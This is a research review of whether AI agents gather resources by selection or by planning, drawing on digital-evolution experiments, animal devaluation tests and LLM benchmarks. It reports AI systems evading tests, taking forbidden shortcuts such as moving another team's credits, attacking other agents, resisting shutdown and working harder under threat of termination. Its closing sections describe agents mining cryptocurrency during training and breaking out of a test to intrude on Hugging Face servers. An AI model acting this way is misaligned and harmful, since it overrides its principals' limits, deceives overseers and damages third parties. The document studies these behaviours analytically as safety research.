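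*Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* reports experiments with populations of 3,600 programs, in which code for computations such as the logical operation AND evolved whenever researchers rewarded it. AND requires at least nine instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, and a single instruction earns nothing by itself. Programs that complete the sequence run faster and leave more offspring, so the ability spreads by descent.

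*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an Avida result known as survival of the flattest. At high mutation rates, programs that copy slowly but still work after a mutation tend to displace faster, more fragile ones. A variant that gains extra processor time can therefore still lose if mutations break too many of its offspring.

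Researchers can also use Avida to test whether a behaviour persists after it stops being rewarded. In the experiments behind *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, researchers took programs that could perform several computations and then rewarded only one of those computations, EQU. The descendants lost most of the others. But populations from two of the ancestors always kept OR, which was no longer rewarded, and often got better at it as they got better at EQU. OR seems to have survived because it accompanied a rewarded trait, much like the green balls in Sober's toy.

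The persistence of outdated behaviour is therefore a less dependable sign of selection than a simple contrast with planning suggests. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, a review of research on living organisms, distinguishes behaviour that no longer helps from behaviour that has become harmful. The first may last for many generations while mutations slowly erode it, but selection removes the second faster. If managers begin retiring agents with large bills, a habit of heavy spending could disappear quickly even though selection had spread it. Leftover habits are thus some evidence against planning, but we can infer little from their absence.

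### Programs that stopped copying under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 first-hand anecdotes, describes the Avida episode most relevant to AI. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, which they could do by performing the computations that earned processor time.

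Ofria set Avida to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

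Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because programs evolved that performed the rewarded computations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

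The programs did not need to represent the test or its purpose to behave this way. The system deleted mutants that copied quickly during the test and kept those that happened to halt. When Ofria changed the inputs, mutation and deletion also produced the next way of passing. People might call the same behaviour deception in a language model, and a careless definition of planning would include it because the programs acted differently when the situation changed.

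A difference between a system's behaviour under test and its behaviour in use is not enough to establish planning. An experimenter would need to put the system in a situation that neither it nor its ancestors had met, and see whether it adapts without further selection. Lehman and colleagues give no population size or number of generations for this episode. The episode shows that selection can produce test evasion, but not how often or how fast it does so.

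### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray's ancestor could already copy itself, and Avida runs also begin with a program that can. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were commands. In every round, the system paired programs at random, ran each pair as one program for up to 8,192 steps and separated the halves again. Some commands copy bytes, so either half can overwrite the other. The researchers set no goal and did not score the programs. Because the number of programs is fixed, a program can leave a copy only by taking another's space.

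The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one program compress to a small size. Copiers took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Turning off random mutation made little difference, because the programs kept altering each other. When the researchers stopped the runs after 128 epochs, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000. In another 1,000 short runs, they planted one working copier at the start, and it took over in just 22 percent. A copier can fail early because half the time it is the second program in its pair, where the first may overwrite it.

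To trace descent directly, the researchers attached a unique tag to every byte in one run, about 8 million tags. In a population with no takeover, the number of surviving tags fell slowly to about 3 million. When a copier took over, the number fell abruptly and a few tags came to dominate. The bytes in the final population were copies of a few originals rather than bytes that had arisen independently in many places.

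Copiers can take over quickly. A copier that doubled its numbers every epoch would fill all 131,072 places in 17 epochs, which would look like a sudden jump in a run of 16,000. But the speed depends on which programs can meet. In a second set-up, the researchers arranged 32,400 programs on a grid and let each interact only with programs within two cells. Copiers then spread as a wave, and the time to take over grew with the length of the grid's sides rather than with the logarithm of the population. An observer of AI systems could look for a similar pattern, because a behaviour that spreads by copying should reach poorly connected groups late, while one that systems work out independently need not appear in that order.

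Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other, a conclusion that two of them have since helped to revise. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognizes individual copiers in *BFF*, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. Interacting programs produced their first copier after about 5 million programs had been checked, on average, while purely random strings took about 29 million. But when the researchers made half of the bytes commands, random strings needed only about 450,000. People had chosen that mixture to suit random search, but the result still shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find copiers.

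Copiers need interactions to spread. Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that would have joined copied pieces of code beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared under most limits, but they no longer took over. The appearance of the first copier and its spread therefore have different causes, and a measure that stops one may not stop the other. For AI agents, limits on copying might contain a resource-gathering variant without preventing new ones from arising.

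Selection also can't begin until there is a program that copies itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no such program arise in billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. But when they planted a self-copying program, its descendants often took over quickly.

### From digital organisms to language-model agents

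Small neural networks are closer to current AI. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, let networks with 32 hidden neurons control simulated bodies. The networks received no reward, but while they survived they had some chance of being copied with random changes. In one task, a jointed arm gained energy by touching a target and died if its energy ran out. The evolved networks whirled the arm around while folding and extending it, so that it swept everywhere the target could be. When movement also used energy, they evolved to reach slowly and precisely instead.

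Copying and death can therefore produce foraging in a neural network. But a network's weights are much harder to interpret than the 80 instructions of Ray's ancestor program, so it is less certain that the network contains no model of the resource.

Digital organisms don't plan, but language-model agents might. An agent can describe what a rented machine costs and how it would speed up a job, so it may well rent one for that reason, but it may also be following an inherited instruction. To help distinguish these, an experimenter in the imagined firm could arrange for extra machines to no longer speed up the work, and let the agents see this. An agent that keeps renting resembles Tierra's parasites searching for absent hosts, while one that stops gives some evidence of planning. As Ofria's experience suggests, the experimenter would also need to check whether earlier agents went through the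 same change and managers retired those that kept renting, because stopping could then be an inherited habit.

AI agents also differ greatly from digital organisms in how their successors arise. A mutant in Tierra usually differs from its parent by one bit, while a developer can rewrite an agent's instructions or retrain its model in a single step. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) warns that evolving AI could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The transmission term could then be large in every round. A useless habit might disappear from a whole fleet of agents in an afternoon, and a new one might appear in every agent at once. Gradual spread and persistence would then both be poor guides to whether selection or optimization was the cause, and the rate of random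 error would hardly matter.

Testing whether resource acquisition depends on copying works better for AI agents. With good records of descent, an observer can still check whether agents that gather resources leave more successors, and a firm can still freeze copying and see whether the trend continues. The main complication is that people copy most agents and have reasons for choosing them, whereas Tierra's queue deleted programs automatically.

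Parasitism, the capture of another program's processor and the evasion of a test all arose in digital organisms without planning, so even behaviour this striking isn't enough to show that an AI agent planned. But this doesn't make planning unlikely in agents that are capable of it. We can't learn from simple programs how often a language model acquires resources for a reason.

The spread of parasites in Tierra, of rewarded computations in Avida and of copiers in random code all combine a large selection term with weak evidence of planning, so they are clear cases of selection-driven acquisition. The first copier in a random population also shows weak evidence of planning, but its selection term is small because it arose before any copier could spread. If a language-model agent took over other agents' processors, as Tierra's hyper-parasites did, and people copied it more often as a result,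 the selection term would again be large. Only experiments on the agent itself could show whether the evidence of planning was strong or weak.

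## Tests of resource seeking in single language models

One way to tell planning from an inherited habit is to make extra machines useless and see whether an agent immediately stops renting them. Psychologists developed this kind of test for laboratory animals because animals can't explain their behavior.

### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson published classic experiments of this type in 1981. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. They then received the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they had an aversion to the reward. When they returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything, and moderately trained animals pressed it less.

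The empty lever matters because if pressing had produced the nauseating food, the animals could have learned by trial and error to stop. Since it produced nothing, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them ill. Adams also found that animals with much longer training kept pressing, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts. The action had become a habit for them. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to the reward's value even after extensive training, so how many times an agent has repeated an action is a poor guide to whether the action is a habit.

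Habits can also fade, but only after contact with the bad outcome. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, devaluing the food did not reduce lever pressing while pressing produced no food. When pressing produced the devalued food again, the animals that had received only saline pressed less. A test of an AI agent should therefore examine its first decision after the change, before it has seen a rented machine fail to help.

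*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* adds a control for general changes in motivation. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had been earning with the lever or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other. They drank similar amounts in both conditions, so fullness alone can't explain the difference. The equivalent control for an AI agent is to send it a notice about an unrelated change and see whether it still cuts its spending.

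In a companion test, contingency degradation, the reward stays as attractive as before but arrives whether or not the animal presses the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then press less, because pressing no longer affects whether they get the reward. A firm could run a similar test by giving every job extra machines for free and checking whether its agents still pay for more.

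An experimenter can also change a language model's goal, which is hard to do with a rat. An agent that rents machines to meet deadlines should stop if the experimenter tells it that only cost matters now. Since stopping could itself be an inherited habit, at least one test should use a situation that neither the agent nor its predecessors have encountered. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, so an invented resource with invented rules is probably the best available approximation.

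### Formal definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea behind these experiments into a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30.

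Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

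Whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer includes in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep operating it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

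An experimenter trying to tell selection from optimization has to stop copying and retraining before the test, because a test that runs long enough to include copying will make selection look like planning. If extra machines stopped helping in the fleet where managers copy heavy spenders, no single agent would react, but the fleet and its managers together would. Heavy spenders would no longer close more jobs, so managers would stop favouring them. A language model can still react when copying and retraining have stopped, since it can read about the change in its prompt.

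MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score rather than a yes or no. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The observer chooses a utility function and imagines a range of decision-makers who pursue it with different degrees of success, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting decision-maker over random guessing. For a single decision it is

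MEG = the highest average of [log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here d is what the system does in situation s, π(d | s) is the probability that an imagined decision-maker would do the same, and n is the number of options. Suppose a mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting decision-maker also goes toward it 80 percent of the time, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two options gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behavior is not random either.

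The score can mislead if the situation never varies. An agent might rent extra machines for every job, under a utility function that gives +1 for renting when machines help or declining when they don't, and −1 otherwise. If machines help with every job, this agent scores 0.69, the same as a careful planner. If they help with half the jobs, the planner still scores 0.69 but the habitual renter drops to 0, because it makes the right choice only half the time. An observer has to include cases in which the resource is useless, as Adams did with the spoiled food.

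*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and criticizes the definition of MacDermott and colleagues on conceptual and technical grounds. The habitual renter supports the general complaint, because its score depends on which jobs the observer includes. But an observer can check whether an agent stops renting machines when they stop helping, without assigning it a utility function. This shows only whether the agent treats the machines as a means, not what it ultimately wants, if it wants anything.

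### A devaluation test on a purchasing agent

Suppose one of the imagined firm's agents buys computing time for software tests, with instructions to finish quickly without wasting money. Renting extra machines costs $5 a job and cuts testing time from an hour to 20 minutes. The agent rents them on 90 of every 100 jobs.

The firm stops all copying and retraining. It also starts the agent afresh for each job, so it can't learn from earlier ones. In the main experiment, a new software licence allows tests to run on only one machine at a time, and the agent reads about this in the documentation before deciding. Renting must still cost something, because a planner has no reason to avoid a useless machine that is free. The table shows the predictions, with made-up numbers for illustration.

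| Change | Jobs with a purchase, if the agent plans | Jobs with a purchase, if it follows an inherited habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Extra machines no longer speed up tests | Close to 0, from the first job | 90 |
| The documentation announces an unrelated change to file storage | 90 | 90 |
| New goal: lowest cost, no deadline | Close to 0 | 90 |
| Extra machines disappear, but an invented "priority token" speeds up tests | About 90, all tokens | Close to 0 |
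| Extra machines are useless and copying resumes | Still close to 0 | Falls over several rounds, if managers retire wasteful agents |

No single row is enough to distinguish selection from optimization. For example, an agent that inherited the instruction "rent extra machines whenever they speed up tests" would stop renting in the main test, as a planner would. But it would probably keep renting when told to minimize cost, and it would have no reason to acquire tokens.

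An agent may keep renting machines because it missed the notice rather than out of habit. In the amphetamine experiments, animals that kept pressing the lever went to the food tray less often, which showed that they had learned to dislike the food. The firm could similarly check what the agent has learned by asking it, in separate runs, how long the tests would take with extra machines. If the agent answers correctly but still rents them, habit is the better explanation.

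### Useful and useless shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, used a design fairly close to this one. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale the services down and request more money, but it also had a tool for moving credits from another team's budget. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs. A program detected shortcuts from the final state of the computer, so the result didn't depend on the agent's explanation. The researchers adjusted only two cases by hand.

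| Change between two versions | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 percentage points |
| The approved procedure stops working | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut instead of forbidding it | +6.2 |
| The rules become vague | +4.8 |
| The instructions call success critical | 0.0 |
| The instructions add an existential threat | −0.5 |

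In the devaluation result (first row), the percentages imply that agents took the permitted shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in about one when it wasn't. A habit of taking any available credits wouldn't produce this difference. Neither would a reluctance to break rules, since both versions permitted the shortcut.

The second row supports the same conclusion. When the rules prohibited the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if it didn't. Most tried the approved procedure first. When that procedure left a shortfall of 500 credits in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

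The evidence is narrower than the table may suggest. Agents took shortcuts in only 86 runs (5.1 percent), 57 of them by two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, so the experiment can't show whether those models would take them out of habit or through planning. The figures also combine the budget task with others in which the shortcut was to override a maintenance lock or keep a machine from shutting down. The researchers compared separate runs rather than first establishing a habit and then removing its reward, as Adams did.

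Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also kept each task's goal the same across versions. The results therefore support a modest kind of planning, in which an agent takes credits because its current task requires them. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and the experiment provides little evidence for or against Bostrom's broader claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same resources.

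### Benchmarks that count power-seeking

Other experiments measure how often models seek resources or power without testing whether they would stop if seeking them became pointless. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server. They defined the minimum resources and permissions that each task required and counted anything beyond that as possible power-seeking. Each model worked through a series of ten tasks 40 times, for 2,800 task runs in all. A language model judged the transcripts, and human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 cases it flagged.

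After this correction, the rate for each model ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent of tasks. Resource acquisition, which the judge scored separately, averaged under 1 percent. The judge could recognize obvious cases, and it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges. But the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge marked harmless, so it may have missed subtler cases.

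In some conditions, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. If models gather power in order to keep running, this threat should have raised the rate of power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 2 percent without the threat and 1 percent with the threat alone. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by doing more work. When it found that its pass rate was 69 percent, it went back to repair earlier tasks much more often under threat than without it. This looks like an attempt to stay in operation, though the agent did not acquire anything to do so.

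Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see the names of upcoming tasks and started on them without instructions, guessing at what they required. Counting excess actions would have made it look like the most power-seeking of the seven models, although the researchers attribute much of this behavior to hallucination.

InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests resource acquisition less directly. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception, but none of these six categories is specifically about gathering money or computing power. The benchmark records what a model writes about such plans. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour.

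In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive training versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose intermediate versions are public. After training on example answers, the model gave instrumental responses to 25 percent of the test tasks. Training on preferences between answers raised this to 38 percent. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, then raised the rate to a peak of 46 percent at step 200, but it had fallen to 12 percent by the final version.

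If optimizing a model toward an objective reliably produced instrumental behaviour, the last stage should have increased that behaviour, but it reduced it overall. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 36 to 22 percent. However, the peak is less certain than the decline. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of responses at step 200, when about half would be expected by chance. The judges agreed on 88 percent of responses from the final version, but high agreement is easier to reach when both find little to flag.

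### Agents that can both reproduce and reason

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests agents that can reproduce, unlike the experiments above. It puts language models into a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, here 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reaching a food source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one with at least 150 units can use energy to produce offspring. Agents can also share energy, or kill others and take theirs. At each step, they write down their thoughts before acting. Their instructions describe these rules but set no goal.

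A population of GPT-4o-mini agents with plenty of food and no option to attack grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a minority saved up much more first.

The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which is consistent with as few as six trials per condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

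In a further experiment, agents had instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models did so every time when the path was safe. When the path crossed a poison zone described in the instructions as deadly, compliance fell to 33 percent for four models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time despite the same warning.

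Agents reproduce in this simulation, but there is almost no opportunity for selection. Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences between parents and offspring, which run the same model with the same instructions, so the selection term is zero. The attacks therefore came from how each model responded to its situation, whether through planning or something else.

One observation resembles a devaluation test. In the larger simulations, agents could no longer reproduce once the population reached 60, so a well-fed agent had little use for more energy. GPT-4.1-mini agents then mostly stopped moving, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. We might expect this if the first model gathered energy for a purpose and the second explored partly by habit. But the researchers did not design the simulation to test this, and exploring might have had other uses.

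A modified simulation could measure both selection and optimization. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents could share a grid, with each offspring inheriting its parent's model. If attacks became more common because GPT-4o agents left more offspring, the increase would appear in the selection term. Assigning models to offspring at random would remove that effect. Researchers could then make stolen energy worthless to test whether the remaining attacks depended on its value.

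*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes longer and more elaborate simulations by the startup Emergence, which ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different models in charge. The company says that agents lied and stole, voted to "kill" one of their own on the basis of false information, and explored ways to survive when they believed that people might shut the experiment down. These are the company's claims about its own platform, and Barkley reports no rates or control conditions that would show why the agents behaved this way.

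Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that Emergence, the company behind the agents, argues that ordinary tests are too short and tidy to reveal such behaviour, and that its agents had time to "evolve" distinct personalities. Emergence may be right about the length of most tests. But an agent that changes over 16 days hasn't evolved by selection unless some agents also leave more copies than others. To show planning, Emergence would need to test whether theft stops when the stolen goods lose their value.

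### Suggestive prompts, stories and recognized tests

Critics of such experiments suspect that the instructions suggest the behaviour to the model. Masumori and Ikegami told their agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, so the instructions mentioned both the act and the reward. Milder wording produced similar behaviour but still listed attacking as an option.

Prompt wording can strongly affect whether a model resists shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had appeared to resist shutdown. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that resistance depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated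 the instruction to allow shutdown. On resource acquisition, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, who saw little scheming in realistic scenarios but found that the rate was highly sensitive to snippets of text that encouraged agency.

Comparing matched versions largely answers this criticism. If both versions contain the same suggestion, the suggestion alone can't explain why agents take a useful shortcut and leave a useless one. *Why did my model do that?* recommends such comparisons but warns that researchers may not know what their change altered. For example, making a shortcut useless could also make it less conspicuous in the agent's files. The unrelated notice in the purchasing test is meant to detect some of these side effects.

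Clearer instructions also reduce the behaviour but don't eliminate it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved procedure in three tasks and reran them with the two Gemini models. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder to report obstacles. Some agents had apparently treated the lack of an approved way forward as permission to improvise.

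Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight over food and money, and Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace their agents' behaviour to it. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent. They suggest that its earlier aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, since a game poses no real threat, but the result fits imitation at least as well. The added sentence did not change what an agent could gain or lose, so a planner with a stable goal should have behaved much the same with or without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, attacking in half the trials either way.

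An experimenter can separate the two by varying the story and the usefulness of the resource independently. *Instrumental Choices* partly does this, and usefulness made a much larger difference than dramatic language. That counts against the agents merely acting out a crisis, but they might still have been imitating competent people, who also avoid pointless shortcuts. An agent that imitates a planner well enough will rent machines whenever a planner would, so this possibility hardly matters to a firm worried about its bills. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do in settings the stories don't cover.

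Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear comments to this effect in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent took no shortcut. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote that violating policy would mean failing an alignment test. Such recognition could be much more common, since models may not write down everything that affects their behaviour. The problem may also be growing. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that mentioned alignment evaluations more often as reinforcement learning went on, and came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

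If recognising a test suppresses a model's shortcuts equally in both versions of a task, a difference between the versions still indicates sensitivity to usefulness. But recognition can also reduce both shortcut rates to zero, leaving nothing to compare, and one version may look more like a test than the other. Realistic tasks reduce these risks but don't eliminate them. A firm can get better evidence from its own records. Licences, prices and software change for ordinary business reasons, and sometimes a resource that agents have been buying suddenly becomes useless. If the agents knew about the change, their next few purchases serve as an unstaged devaluation test, provided the firm examines them before it retrains or replaces the agents.

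## Two incidents in which agents took resources during training and testing

Two AI developers have published accounts of agents that took resources nobody had told them to take. One agent mined cryptocurrency during training. In the other case, hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers during a test. Neither event was an experiment, so there was no control condition, and most of the evidence about causes comes from logs.

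### Cryptocurrency mining by ROME

ROME is an agent that writes software, built on the open model family Qwen3. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes an incident during its training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

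The developers first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes (single attempts at a task) in which ROME was running code. The logs showed that ROME itself had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one episode it opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

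No prompt asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. That phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect may not. Mining would be instrumental if ROME did it to get coins to spend on something useful for its task. But the developers report no attempt to spend them, and mining uses processors that a coding agent could use for its task. They also don't say how many episodes involved mining, or quote anything ROME wrote before the mining began.

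At least five explanations are worth considering, and more detailed logs could help to separate them.

| Explanation | Log evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Random exploration | Mining appears in a small, steady share of episodes from the start, among other pointless commands, and has no relation to reward |
| Imitation of training text | The commands closely match public scripts, and mining is about as common before reinforcement learning as after it |
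| Rewarded behaviour | Episodes with mining earn more reward than similar episodes without it, and mining becomes more common as training goes on |
| A plan | ROME writes down a use for the money before it starts mining, and later checks the balance or tries to spend it |
| Outside compromise | The traffic continues when ROME isn't running code, or the commands come from a file that someone planted |

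The matching timestamps are good evidence against an intruder working independently of ROME. They are weaker evidence against planted instructions, since an agent that reads a file containing such instructions may carry them out itself. The developers later put hidden instructions into practice tasks to train ROME to resist them, but they don't report looking for any in the episodes where mining occurred.

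Mining software needs an address to pay coins to, so knowing who owned that address would help explain the mining. An address that criminals had used elsewhere would suggest a planted file, and one from a public tutorial would suggest imitation. If ROME had created a new account and kept the key, planning would look more likely.

The irregular timing of the alerts is weak evidence either way, because mining could have become steadily more common per thousand episodes and still have set off the firewall at unpredictable hours. Exploration and imitation are also hard to separate, because what a language model tries at random depends on the text it learned from.

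### Reinforcement learning as selection inside one model

Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts at a task more likely. If reward made ROME mine more often, then training selected for mining in this sense, which differs from managers selecting agents to copy.

Suppose ROME mined in 1 percent of its episodes, and earned an average reward of 0.6 in those episodes and 0.5 in the rest. The average reward across all episodes would be 0.501. If each round of training multiplied a behaviour's frequency by its average reward divided by this overall average, mining would rise to 0.01 × 0.6 / 0.501, or about 1.2 percent, after one round. It would pass 50 percent in the 26th round. This is the rule q′ = q × w / w̄ from the Price equation, with behaviours in place of agents and reward in place of the copying rate. Real training algorithms follow it only roughly.

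With equal rewards, mining would stay near 1 percent, apart from chance variation. Mining could well have earned less reward, since it competes with the task for processors. But it might still have spread by accompanying something useful, like the green balls in Sober's toy. ROME's training algorithm assigns credit to whole chunks of interaction rather than individual tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. If ROME started mining in the same chunk where it fixed a bug, training might have strengthened both.

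The researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have developed this way of thinking into the behavioral selection model. Its units are cognitive patterns, the pieces of computation inside an AI system that drive what it does. A pattern tends to survive training if the actions it causes lead the training process to keep it. Three kinds of pattern could do well:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over the deployed system, for its own sake.
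- A schemer wants that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass or flattering the user.

All three can behave identically in training, so an observer can't tell from the rewards alone which one is present. But they may behave very differently after deployment. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had more to gain, while a kludge would probably not pursue any elaborate new strategy.

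Mining would be odd behavior for either a reward-seeker or a schemer. The developers mention no reward for it, and a schemer trying to get through training unnoticed would avoid setting off the firewall. A kludge or a leftover from the training text seems more likely, though a clumsy schemer is possible.

None of this is selection among deployed systems, since ROME's mining did not lead anyone to copy it. Reinforcement learning changes the frequency of behaviours inside a single set of weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Because developers choose the reward, reinforcement learning is a form of breeder selection, in which humans set the criteria of success and control copying. In the Price equation for deployed systems, the effects of training count as transmission.

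The two kinds of selection also need different remedies. A firm that stopped copying its agents would not change the training process. ROME's developers responded by adding training examples in which an agent completes risky tasks safely.

The behavioral selection model leaves out factors that could matter a great deal, including the effects of an AI system's deliberation and of habits that pass from one running agent to another. Both were important in the second incident.

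### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet.

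*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

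According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained access, data and computing power far beyond what OpenAI had given them.

The incident began with tasks that no agent could complete. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, which the test's creators did not intend. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these programs. This fits the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that agents took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the approved procedure failed.

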